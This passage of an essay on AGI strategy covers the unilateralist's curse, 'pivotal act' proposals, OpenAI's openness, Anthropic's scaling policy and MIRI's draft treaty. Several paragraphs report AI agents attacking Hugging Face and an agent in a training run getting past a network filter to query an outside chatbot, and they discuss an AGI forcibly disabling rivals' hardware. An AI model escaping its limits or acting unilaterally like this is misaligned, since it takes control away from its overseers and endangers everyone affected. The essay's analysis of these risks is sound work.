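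Neither race model tests this claim about how people behave, because both derive their results from assumptions. A good test would compare what customers, regulators and rival companies do before and after a developer publishes reassuring safety results, while the AI's abilities stay the same. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show how much people relaxed because it seemed safe, since human feedback made it more useful as well as more polite. In Anthropic's dispute with the US government, the government was reacting against the limits the company had set, so that isn't a case of reassurance either.

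### The unilateralist's curse

Groups that want the same thing and never compete can still do harm if any one of them can make a decision for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose ten groups worried about AGI each consider the same harmful plan, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 groups, it is about 92%. This can happen even if no group is reckless or selfish. The group that acts is the one that made the largest mistake, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

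The curse applies when one group can act without the others' help and the others can't undo the result. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their measurements on nuclear chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and the attempt at secrecy soon collapsed. The curse would have applied to launching an AGI that nobody could stop, but it didn't apply to SI's work on Friendliness theory, because other people could ignore a bad theory.

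Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that groups in this situation should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They called this the principle of conformity and described several ways to follow it. The groups can share and discuss their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each group can adjust its judgement because others disagree. Or they can all defer to a rule or an institution, such as a majority vote.

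The adjustment can be large. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each group has a 40% chance of recognising a good plan and a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one. A group that likes the plan and considers only its own judgment will think the plan is 89% likely to be good. If it then learns that the other nine groups considered the plan and rejected it, the probability falls to 11%. If one of the nine likes the plan and the other eight reject it, the probability is 62%. The others' silence is much weaker evidence if they have never thought about the plan.

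The main objection to deference is that it also blocks good plans, especially unfamiliar ones. The table uses the same figures.

| Groups that must agree | Chance that a harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 95% |
| 6 | less than 0.001% | 17% |
| 10 | almost zero | 0.01% |

A majority vote would stop five good plans out of six. Requiring the agreement of one other group is far better in this example, because it removes most of the danger and blocks few good plans. Real groups often read the same essays and make the same mistakes, so the chance of a lone mistaken actor is lower than 40%, but a second opinion also protects them less.

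SI might not have survived if it had strictly deferred to other AI researchers, because most of them didn't share its concern in its early years. However, deference only has to cover acts that others can't reverse. SI could have kept publishing warnings and studying the problem while promising not to launch an AGI without agreement from people outside the organisation.

### The pivotal act

The curse is most serious for what supporters call a pivotal act, a single act large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. Yudkowsky hoped a limited AGI might perform one. Some supporters insist on a strict definition. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, quotes an article warning that people will otherwise stretch the term to cover anything useful. For example, a machine that could tell which mathematical statements are provable would help mathematics, but would be only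 one contribution among many to a better future.

The usual proposal is that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else from building their own. The stock example is an AGI that makes tiny machines to melt the world's AI chips, although a commenter explained that this illustrates how powerful the AGI would have to be and isn't a working plan.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch criticised the proposal. He accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first group must therefore shut the others down by force, whether through hacking, destroying hardware, propaganda campaigns or threats. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could show these to influential outsiders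 and help them regulate the technology.

Most of his objections concern the years before the act. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and its own staff will start to distrust one another as the company grows. When employees leave, rivals will learn of the plan and fear for their property and even physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, announcing a pivotal act raises *e* for everyone. If the company gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop it.

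Critch still thought humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet. He objected to letting AGI companies build that capability and decide when to use it.

The strongest reply came from a commenter Critch addresses as John. He pointed out that Critch had listed problems with acting alone but had never compared them with the difficulty of getting all major governments to act together. Governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, although its risks are easier to understand than AGI's and there is much less money in it. John thought that aiming to act alone made success "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely, even after allowing for how others would react.

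That claim requires extreme pessimism about governments. If acting alone is at least 100 times more likely to succeed, joint action has at most a 1% chance, because no plan's chance can exceed 100%. If acting alone has only a 10% chance, joint action has at most 0.1%. After a year in which governments moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, John conceded in a comment that he should lose some credit for his prediction, though he still didn't expect a ban. Yudkowsky, less moved by Critch's case, called the emergency capability "obviously impossible in real life" and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

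Other defenders doubted that the plan would make the race worse, since companies already had plenty of reasons to hurry. That is a fair point about commercial competition, but rivals who fear sabotage have another reason to hurry and a reason to refuse any agreement.

Even some readers who were open to pivotal acts saw a practical problem. If a company melted the world's chips, every government would become its enemy, and factories could make more chips. To prevent this, the AGI would have to defeat every army or persuade every government, and the company would in effect have to run the world. An AGI that could do all this safely might be nearly as hard to build as a full Friendly AI, yet people proposed pivotal acts largely because they thought a Friendly AI was out of reach. Nobody in the discussion claimed to have a worked-out plan, but defenders suggested quieter acts, such as using a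 limited AGI to copy human minds into computers, where they could think about the problem for a thousand subjective years.

One commenter thought a team could decide whether to launch its AGI by weighing the risk that it was unsafe against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. Because of the unilateralist's curse, the result can be biased even if no team is. If ten teams would each act once they believed their AGI was safe, and each had a 5% chance of believing this wrongly, then in up to 40% of such cases a team would launch an unsafe AGI to save humanity. The figure could be lower, because a team with a safe AGI might act first and stop the others. But careful checks take time, so the teams that are wrong are likely to be ready sooner.

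In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions bring about the same change through many separate acts. He admitted this would take more coordination, but thought it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. According to a commenter's summary of the exchange under Critch's sequel, Yudkowsky replied that even Critch's example of such a process included steps that mainstream politics would not accept.

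Another commenter suggested a compromise: a company would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and shut down other projects itself only if governments failed to act. Someone else replied that this backup could easily become the whole plan, because the company might decide to use it very early. Governments would also know about the threat while they negotiated. The company could make early use less likely by giving the decision to outsiders, but it would then have to accept their refusal even if it was certain they were wrong.

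## Building advanced AI in order to make it safe

A pivotal act requires a careful group to have a powerful AI before anyone else does. Other people who share the general concern have drawn a milder conclusion and founded companies to build advanced AI, hoping to make it safer than others would. OpenAI began this way in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. SI produced theories that other developers could ignore, but these two companies train some of the most capable AIs in the world, so they can do far more good or harm than SI could.

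### OpenAI and safety through openness

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in promised donations. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted the world to have a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents.

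In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman and Musk explained how publishing would make AI safer, which the statement leaves out. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman argued that most people are good, so if everyone has AI, the many AIs used by good people can contain the few used by bad people. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a criminal got hold of it.

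Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He thought it was premature to ask who would use a superhuman AI, because nobody knew how to build one that people could control. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing. Dr. Good needs a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. But if he then publishes his results, Dr. Amoral downloads them and catches up.

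This argument assumes that AI will jump quickly to superhuman abilities and that superhuman AI will be hard to control. Alexander agreed that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness stops one company from gaining too much power. But he didn't think this benefit was worth the danger, since competitors had overtaken Microsoft when people feared its monopoly, and governments could break up a company that grew too strong.

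In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing safety methods and an organisation's goals was probably good, but he worried about publishing code and scientific results. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race is closer. A leader who is nine months ahead can spend six months adding safeguards to a finished AI and still launch first. If openness has cut the lead to two months, the leader has to give up either the safeguards or first place. The leader faces the same choice if a safeguard makes the AI slower.

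Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that good AIs would restrain bad ones. Developers who build on the same published code may all reproduce the same flaw. Competition between AIs also doesn't guarantee that any of them will protect people. Humans competed with one another, but this did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

Alexander accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and she thought many people were right to fear such a concentration of power. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by pointing to the computing resources that the first human-level AI would need. If it needs enough of them, a careless amateur who downloads the program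 can't run it. This argument has held up fairly well, because training a frontier model now takes data centres that only large companies and states can afford. But one of those companies may be run by someone as indifferent to safety as Alexander's Dr. Amoral.

The dispute continues over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes calls to ban them now that AIs have become very good at hacking. Defenders of open-weight models reply that criminals will get them anyway and that everyone else can use them for protection. Altman made a similar argument in 2015.

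### How OpenAI retreated

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted part of the criticism almost at once. In an email from early 2016, quoted by Willison (2024), he repeated Alexander's argument that if AI improves suddenly and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy in the meantime. Bostrom likewise observed that talented researchers in the field generally prefer employers who let them publish. Openness was therefore partly a hiring policy, and Sutskever had less faith in it as a safety measure than Altman and Musk had expressed in public.

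The founders had, however, attached a safety condition. *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both reproduce the December 2015 statement with the words "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the version now on OpenAI's website, the phrase ends at "as possible".

By the time OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, its stated mission was to build safe AGI and distribute the benefits widely, which is different from distributing the AI itself. In 2019 it held back its full GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. ACM SIGAI, an association of AI researchers, quoted a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that this decision endangered the norm of open publication. OpenAI later sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, and published very little about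 how it had built GPT-4.

Alexander and Bostrom had largely won the argument. But OpenAI had given openness as the reason it was safer than Google, and without it OpenAI was mainly one more organisation trying to build AGI. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI's arrival made DeepMind, Google's AI company, more dangerous by giving it a credible competitor close behind. OpenAI employed good safety researchers, but DeepMind also had a safety team, and many of OpenAI's researchers could probably have worked there. A better defence is that somebody would have challenged DeepMind anyway. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all doing serious AI research in 2015, though none of them had made AGI its main purpose.

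### Warnings that attracted builders

Alexander was troubled that the people behind OpenAI knew about the danger. Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and others involved had read Bostrom and were deeply worried. Alexander guessed that they were acting out of desperation, because careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected.

Some of the people who funded SI's warnings also funded attempts to build AGI. Thiel backed SI and then OpenAI. Tallinn, who had defended SI to Karnofsky in 2011, invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to raise money and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had helped to make that decision,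 so he knew about it directly, though he may also have been teasing a critic.

In a 2023 essay on spreading messages about AI, Karnofsky warned that to convince someone AI is dangerous, you usually have to convince them first that it could be extremely powerful. They may find that power exciting and never go on to consider the danger.

This evidence concerns a handful of people, and nobody knows what they would have done without the warnings. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a different account of his motives. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would help cure diseases, and that he came to understand its risks soon afterwards (though he had already discussed a possible AGI disaster in the 2011 call). The warnings may also have made some builders more careful.

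Even so, the evidence makes it less clear that SI deserves the credit Tallinn gave it for raising awareness. Karnofsky treats the concern as shared and the approach as the source of danger. But if people who hear the concern respond by building AGI before someone worse does, spreading the concern can be dangerous too.

### Anthropic's premises

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, so he accepts the no-organisation baseline. His case has three premises.

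1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Safety researchers need to work on the most capable models.
3. A careful company at the front can change how other companies behave and what laws governments pass.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) supports the first premise with scaling laws, which describe how an AI's performance improves with its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. GPT-3 used about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and Anthropic expected the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow about 1,000-fold in five years. Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It might have preferred slower progress, but said it had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for.

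Anthropic's founders helped make this forecast come true. According to the company, several of them worked out the scaling laws in 2019, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, which showed everyone else what scaling could do. Besides, as with RLHF, making powerful AI arrive sooner can do harm even if somebody else would eventually have built it.

In 2023, Anthropic's answer was to hold back. It generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, and it did not release the first version of its model Claude, trained in spring 2022, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That was a good answer for a company in second or third place. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race, and Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". He now relies more on the claims that nobody can feasibly stop AI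 development and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These claims support competing with China, but they are much weaker reasons to compete with OpenAI and Google, which could compete with China without Anthropic.

To support the second premise, Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in AIs close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models. Debate, one such method, needed models about 100 times larger than Christiano had expected. Researchers who can only send questions to another company's model can't retrain it or study its internal workings. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says that if the company can't get enough computing power or misses a technical breakthrough, its safety work suffers too.

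But safety researchers can get access to a frontier model without founding a company to train one. An existing developer could give them access, or a government could require it to. Amodei himself now wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and if that works, outsiders will be able to do much of the work that, under the second premise, only insiders can do. Anthropic's reply is that research isn't enough, because some organisation also has to build the results into real systems quickly. That is true, and few developers would have given outsiders this kind of access in 2021, but the reply gets weaker as access improves.

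Timing is also a problem for this strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time could barely act on their own. If so, access to frontier models did little for alignment research in Anthropic's first years, and most of the benefit has to come from research on current and later models, even though the added competition began much earlier.

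Amodei calls the process in the third premise a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The best public example is Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that more capable models would need. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar frameworks, an idea lawmakers then put into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Amodei had argued that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

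The software designer Andy Matuschak had found the 2023 document unpersuasive, complaining in *Anthropic* that it left out the enormous incentives for founders, funders and employees to speed up, and did not explain how other companies would respond. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the second point more sharply in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He objects that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, encourages rivals to run both races. Amodei admits that a company can start a race to the top from second place, though with less force.

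He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed. The two state laws are evidence for the third premise, but they mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, and a company can write a weak plan.

### The arithmetic of a careful entrant

The net effect of a company like Anthropic depends on how much safer it is, how likely it is to be first and how its rivals react. In an invented example, each existing company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds the first AGI. A careful entrant with a 10% risk takes a quarter of the chances of being first. The average risk falls to

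0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%.

But another competitor may make everyone hurry, as the race models predict. If this adds 2.5 percentage points to every company's risk, including the entrant's, the average becomes

0.75 × 22.5% + 0.25 × 12.5% = 20%,

and the gain is gone. If the entrant's share of the chances is *k*, its own risk is *r* and its rivals' risk is *R*, it lowers the average as long as the added competition costs less than *k*(*R* − *r*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

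| Assumption | Average risk without added pressure | Added pressure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| The entrant takes half the chances | 15% | 5 points |
| Rivals copy the entrant, and their risk falls to 18% | 16% | 4 points |
| The entrant's own risk is 18% | 19.5% | 0.5 points |
| The entrant's founders leave one of three equal rivals, whose risk rises to 26% | 19% | 1 point |

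Amodei's argument depends on having a large share of the chances and on rivals copying good practices. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI also matters, because they might have made OpenAI more careful by staying. The averages also leave out any harm the entrant does by making AGI arrive sooner.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's own risk depends partly on whether it would stop when its safeguards were inadequate. It made public commitments about this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, with a commitment to pause development. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company would have to "temporarily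 pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor (February 2026) reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, the company publishes a roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, along with reports on the risks of its models. Mowshowitz describes this as a move from fixed barriers to arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

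An insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had always allowed revisions, and it warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. In the comments, a reader quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which a developer promises to delay an AI "if needed" until the safeguards are ready. The reader granted that this did not explicitly promise to pause alone, but thought it would be odd if the promise had an unstated exception, "unless the others carry on".

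The invented numbers show why a careful company might refuse to pause alone. Suppose it can't get its safeguards ready, so its risk is 18% instead of 10%. The average risk is 19.5% if it carries on, and 20% if it drops out and its rivals take its share of the chances. Carrying on is slightly safer, but the same reasoning would justify any risk below 20%, so the most reckless companies would in effect set the standard for the careful one.

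The calculation also assumes that a pause wouldn't change the rivals' behaviour. If a public pause by the leading safety-minded company led them to reduce their risk by one percentage point, the average would be 19%, and pausing would be the better choice. Anthropic would struggle to justify assuming that its pause would have no effect on rivals while claiming that its example influences the whole industry.

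The dropped pledge counts against the approach because competition changed the careful company's behaviour. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. Companies that copy one another's safety policies can also copy decisions to weaken them.

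### Pauses in practice

Both companies did pause some work later in the year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. According to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own testing failures.

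In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

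These decisions count modestly in favour of the approach. They show that a frontier developer will sometimes stop valuable work when no law requires it. They also weaken the claim that no company can pause alone and stay competitive, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest run. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back much less than a pause of a year would.

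The pauses also came after something had gone wrong. A developer that waits for an accident before stopping is relying on the first one being small, when it could prevent that accident by stopping at a threshold set in advance. Each company then decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he said could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research before AIs reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

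Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In remarks that appear in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In his November sequel, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and notes that the White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps across the industry.

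Anthropic made a specific commitment and its closest rival publicly promised to match it, which is probably the clearest evidence for a race to the top. This was also the easiest of the three steps. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they don't slow it down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public.

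The second and third steps depend on governments, over which Anthropic had much less influence. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. A few days before the essay appeared, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. Amodei has long argued that democracies must stay ahead of China. Bessent used much the same argument against slowing down, which is the sort of backfire Karnofsky had warned about.

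The timing of the essay fits both a sincere and a cynical reading. Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A careful company that saw the danger coming would ask everyone to slow down, but so would a company that wanted to keep its lead. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

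Sacrifices that Anthropic makes alone would help distinguish these readings. Slowing its most profitable work while its rivals carried on would be strong evidence of sincerity. A proposal that slows everyone equally is much weaker evidence, because it preserves the leader's advantage.

### Resignations and outside grades

Some people who work on advanced AI share the concern but reject the approach. In the same month, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. NDTV (September 2026) reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning probably cost him money. One resignation shows little about what most employees think, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

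Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon publicly and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He could say this publicly, which suggests the company is open about risk, but his assessment casts doubt on its progress.

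Hubinger's assessment is especially relevant because Anthropic wrote in 2023 that, in a pessimistic scenario where nobody can make very advanced AI safe, its role would be to warn others and help stop development. It added that it should act as though this scenario might be real until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei still believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he gives no test that an outsider could use to judge when that point has come. The old policy's commitment to pause was the nearest thing to one.

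The reviewers who noticed the weakened commitments also graded the companies for an index published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven of them assessed the companies on 37 indicators, based largely on public documents. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. Several panel members are very worried about AI, so the low grades partly reflect a demanding standard. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

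A panel's strictness affects the grades more than the ranking, and the ranking supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals. But the case for its approach depends more on the size of the gap. Grades are not probabilities of catastrophe, but the difference between C+ and C gives little reason to think that Anthropic's risk is half that of OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had never existed and xAI or DeepSeek had taken its place at the front, safety could have suffered greatly. Karpf, however, describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, which suggests that it has mainly displaced OpenAI. If the real difference in risk between those two is 2 points rather than 10, giving Anthropic a one-in-four chance of being first in OpenAI's place lowers the overall risk by only half a point, and a small increase in competitive pressure would cancel that gain.

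## Campaigning for a halt

Anthropic's founders shared the general concern and decided to build frontier AI themselves, while MIRI decided that nobody should build it. By 2024 MIRI was prioritising campaigning over research, partly because it had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop, as it wrote in its April newsletter. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) describes the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

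Yudkowsky and Soares made the public case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. If that is true, a halt that works is far better than a race. But campaigning for a halt could still raise the risk if it leads governments to adopt the wrong kind.

### MIRI's draft agreement

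An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), adapted parts of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties into a moratorium on dangerous AI. MIRI's much more detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles, with their reasons and a historical precedent for most of them.

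The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval, inspectors would monitor the training, and only techniques on an approved list would be legal. Anything larger would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is well below what companies were already doing. People could keep using existing models and retrain them with up to 10²³ operations.

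To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and put them under supervision. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the lower limit but not easily the upper one.

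The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of most of them.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, which could add members later. The halt might last decades. It could end once alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success, experts agreed that their methods worked on a superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse.

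Scher and colleagues admit that with a halt, people would lose useful AI, the US would lose its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable.

### Three kinds of halt

A one-country pause binds only the developers in the country that adopts it. A treaty binds every country that signs, and under MIRI's draft the signatories could also act against countries that don't. A conditional halt starts only when a condition is met, such as a rival agreeing to stop or an AI reaching a dangerous level of ability.

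In the earlier waiting formula, *h* is the yearly chance that another developer causes a catastrophe. A treaty that works lowers *h* for as long as it lasts, but a one-country pause leaves *h* about the same, or raises it if the work moves to more reckless developers.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a dangerous AI before halting development, because nobody can reliably predict when one will appear. Once one exists, governments also have to control everyone who runs a copy, which is harder than controlling the few who can train one. Their objection doesn't apply to a promise to stop when rivals stop.

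### Moving the work elsewhere

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) collects most of the ways a halt might raise the risk. Belrose, an AI researcher, distinguishes the pause its supporters would impose if they could from the one governments are most likely to adopt. She expects the latter to cover some Western countries but not China.

If only some countries paused, the researchers who care least about safety would take jobs with companies in other countries, perhaps remotely. Some would work illegally, using computers rented abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more to overtake the countries inside it. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a poorly enforced pause.

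MIRI's researchers mostly agree with this part of Belrose's case. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty that covers every country. Belrose's argument is strong against a one-country pause, but it does not count against a treaty that countries obey.

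### Secret programmes

A country could also sign the treaty and cheat, which would be harder the more chips it had to hide. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 10²⁶ operations to train (an invented figure) and the country wants to train one secretly in five months. With chips running at half their peak speed, it would need about 16,000 H100s, which would take a large and conspicuous data centre.

But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows what happens if that continues during the halt.

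| Years of progress in algorithms | H100s needed | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | $500 million |
| 2 | 1,800 | $56 million |
| 4 | 200 | $6 million |
| 6 | 22 | $0.7 million |

After a little over six years, the programme would fit in a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. A halt that limits only computing power would therefore work for only a limited time, so the draft also bans research. MIRI's researchers dislike this ban, which is the hardest part of their proposal to enforce. They concede that a search for a completely different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

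A country could demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and inspectors would have to get in within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the US and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own spies.

### A sudden jump when the halt ends

Most proposals for a pause in 2023 did not restrict hardware development. Belrose calculated that if computing power per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, its usual rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of it at once. AI would then improve in one large jump rather than in small steps, leaving researchers little time to find and correct mistakes.

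Governments could prevent the worst of this by raising the limit gradually. If they doubled it once a year, releasing a 16-fold gain would take four years. Belrose replies that four years is still shorter than the ten it would have taken without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule while other countries were catching up.

Her objection is weaker against a halt that also covers research. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year for ten years, developers would return with about a 59,000-fold gain from algorithms on top of the 16-fold gain from chips. A research ban would prevent most of the gain from algorithms but not the gain from chips, because MIRI's draft lets factories keep making AI chips under monitoring. A country that openly broke the treaty would have those chips ready to use.

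Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would decommission the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI. The danger of a sudden jump therefore comes partly from trying to make the treaty acceptable.

### Alignment research without new models

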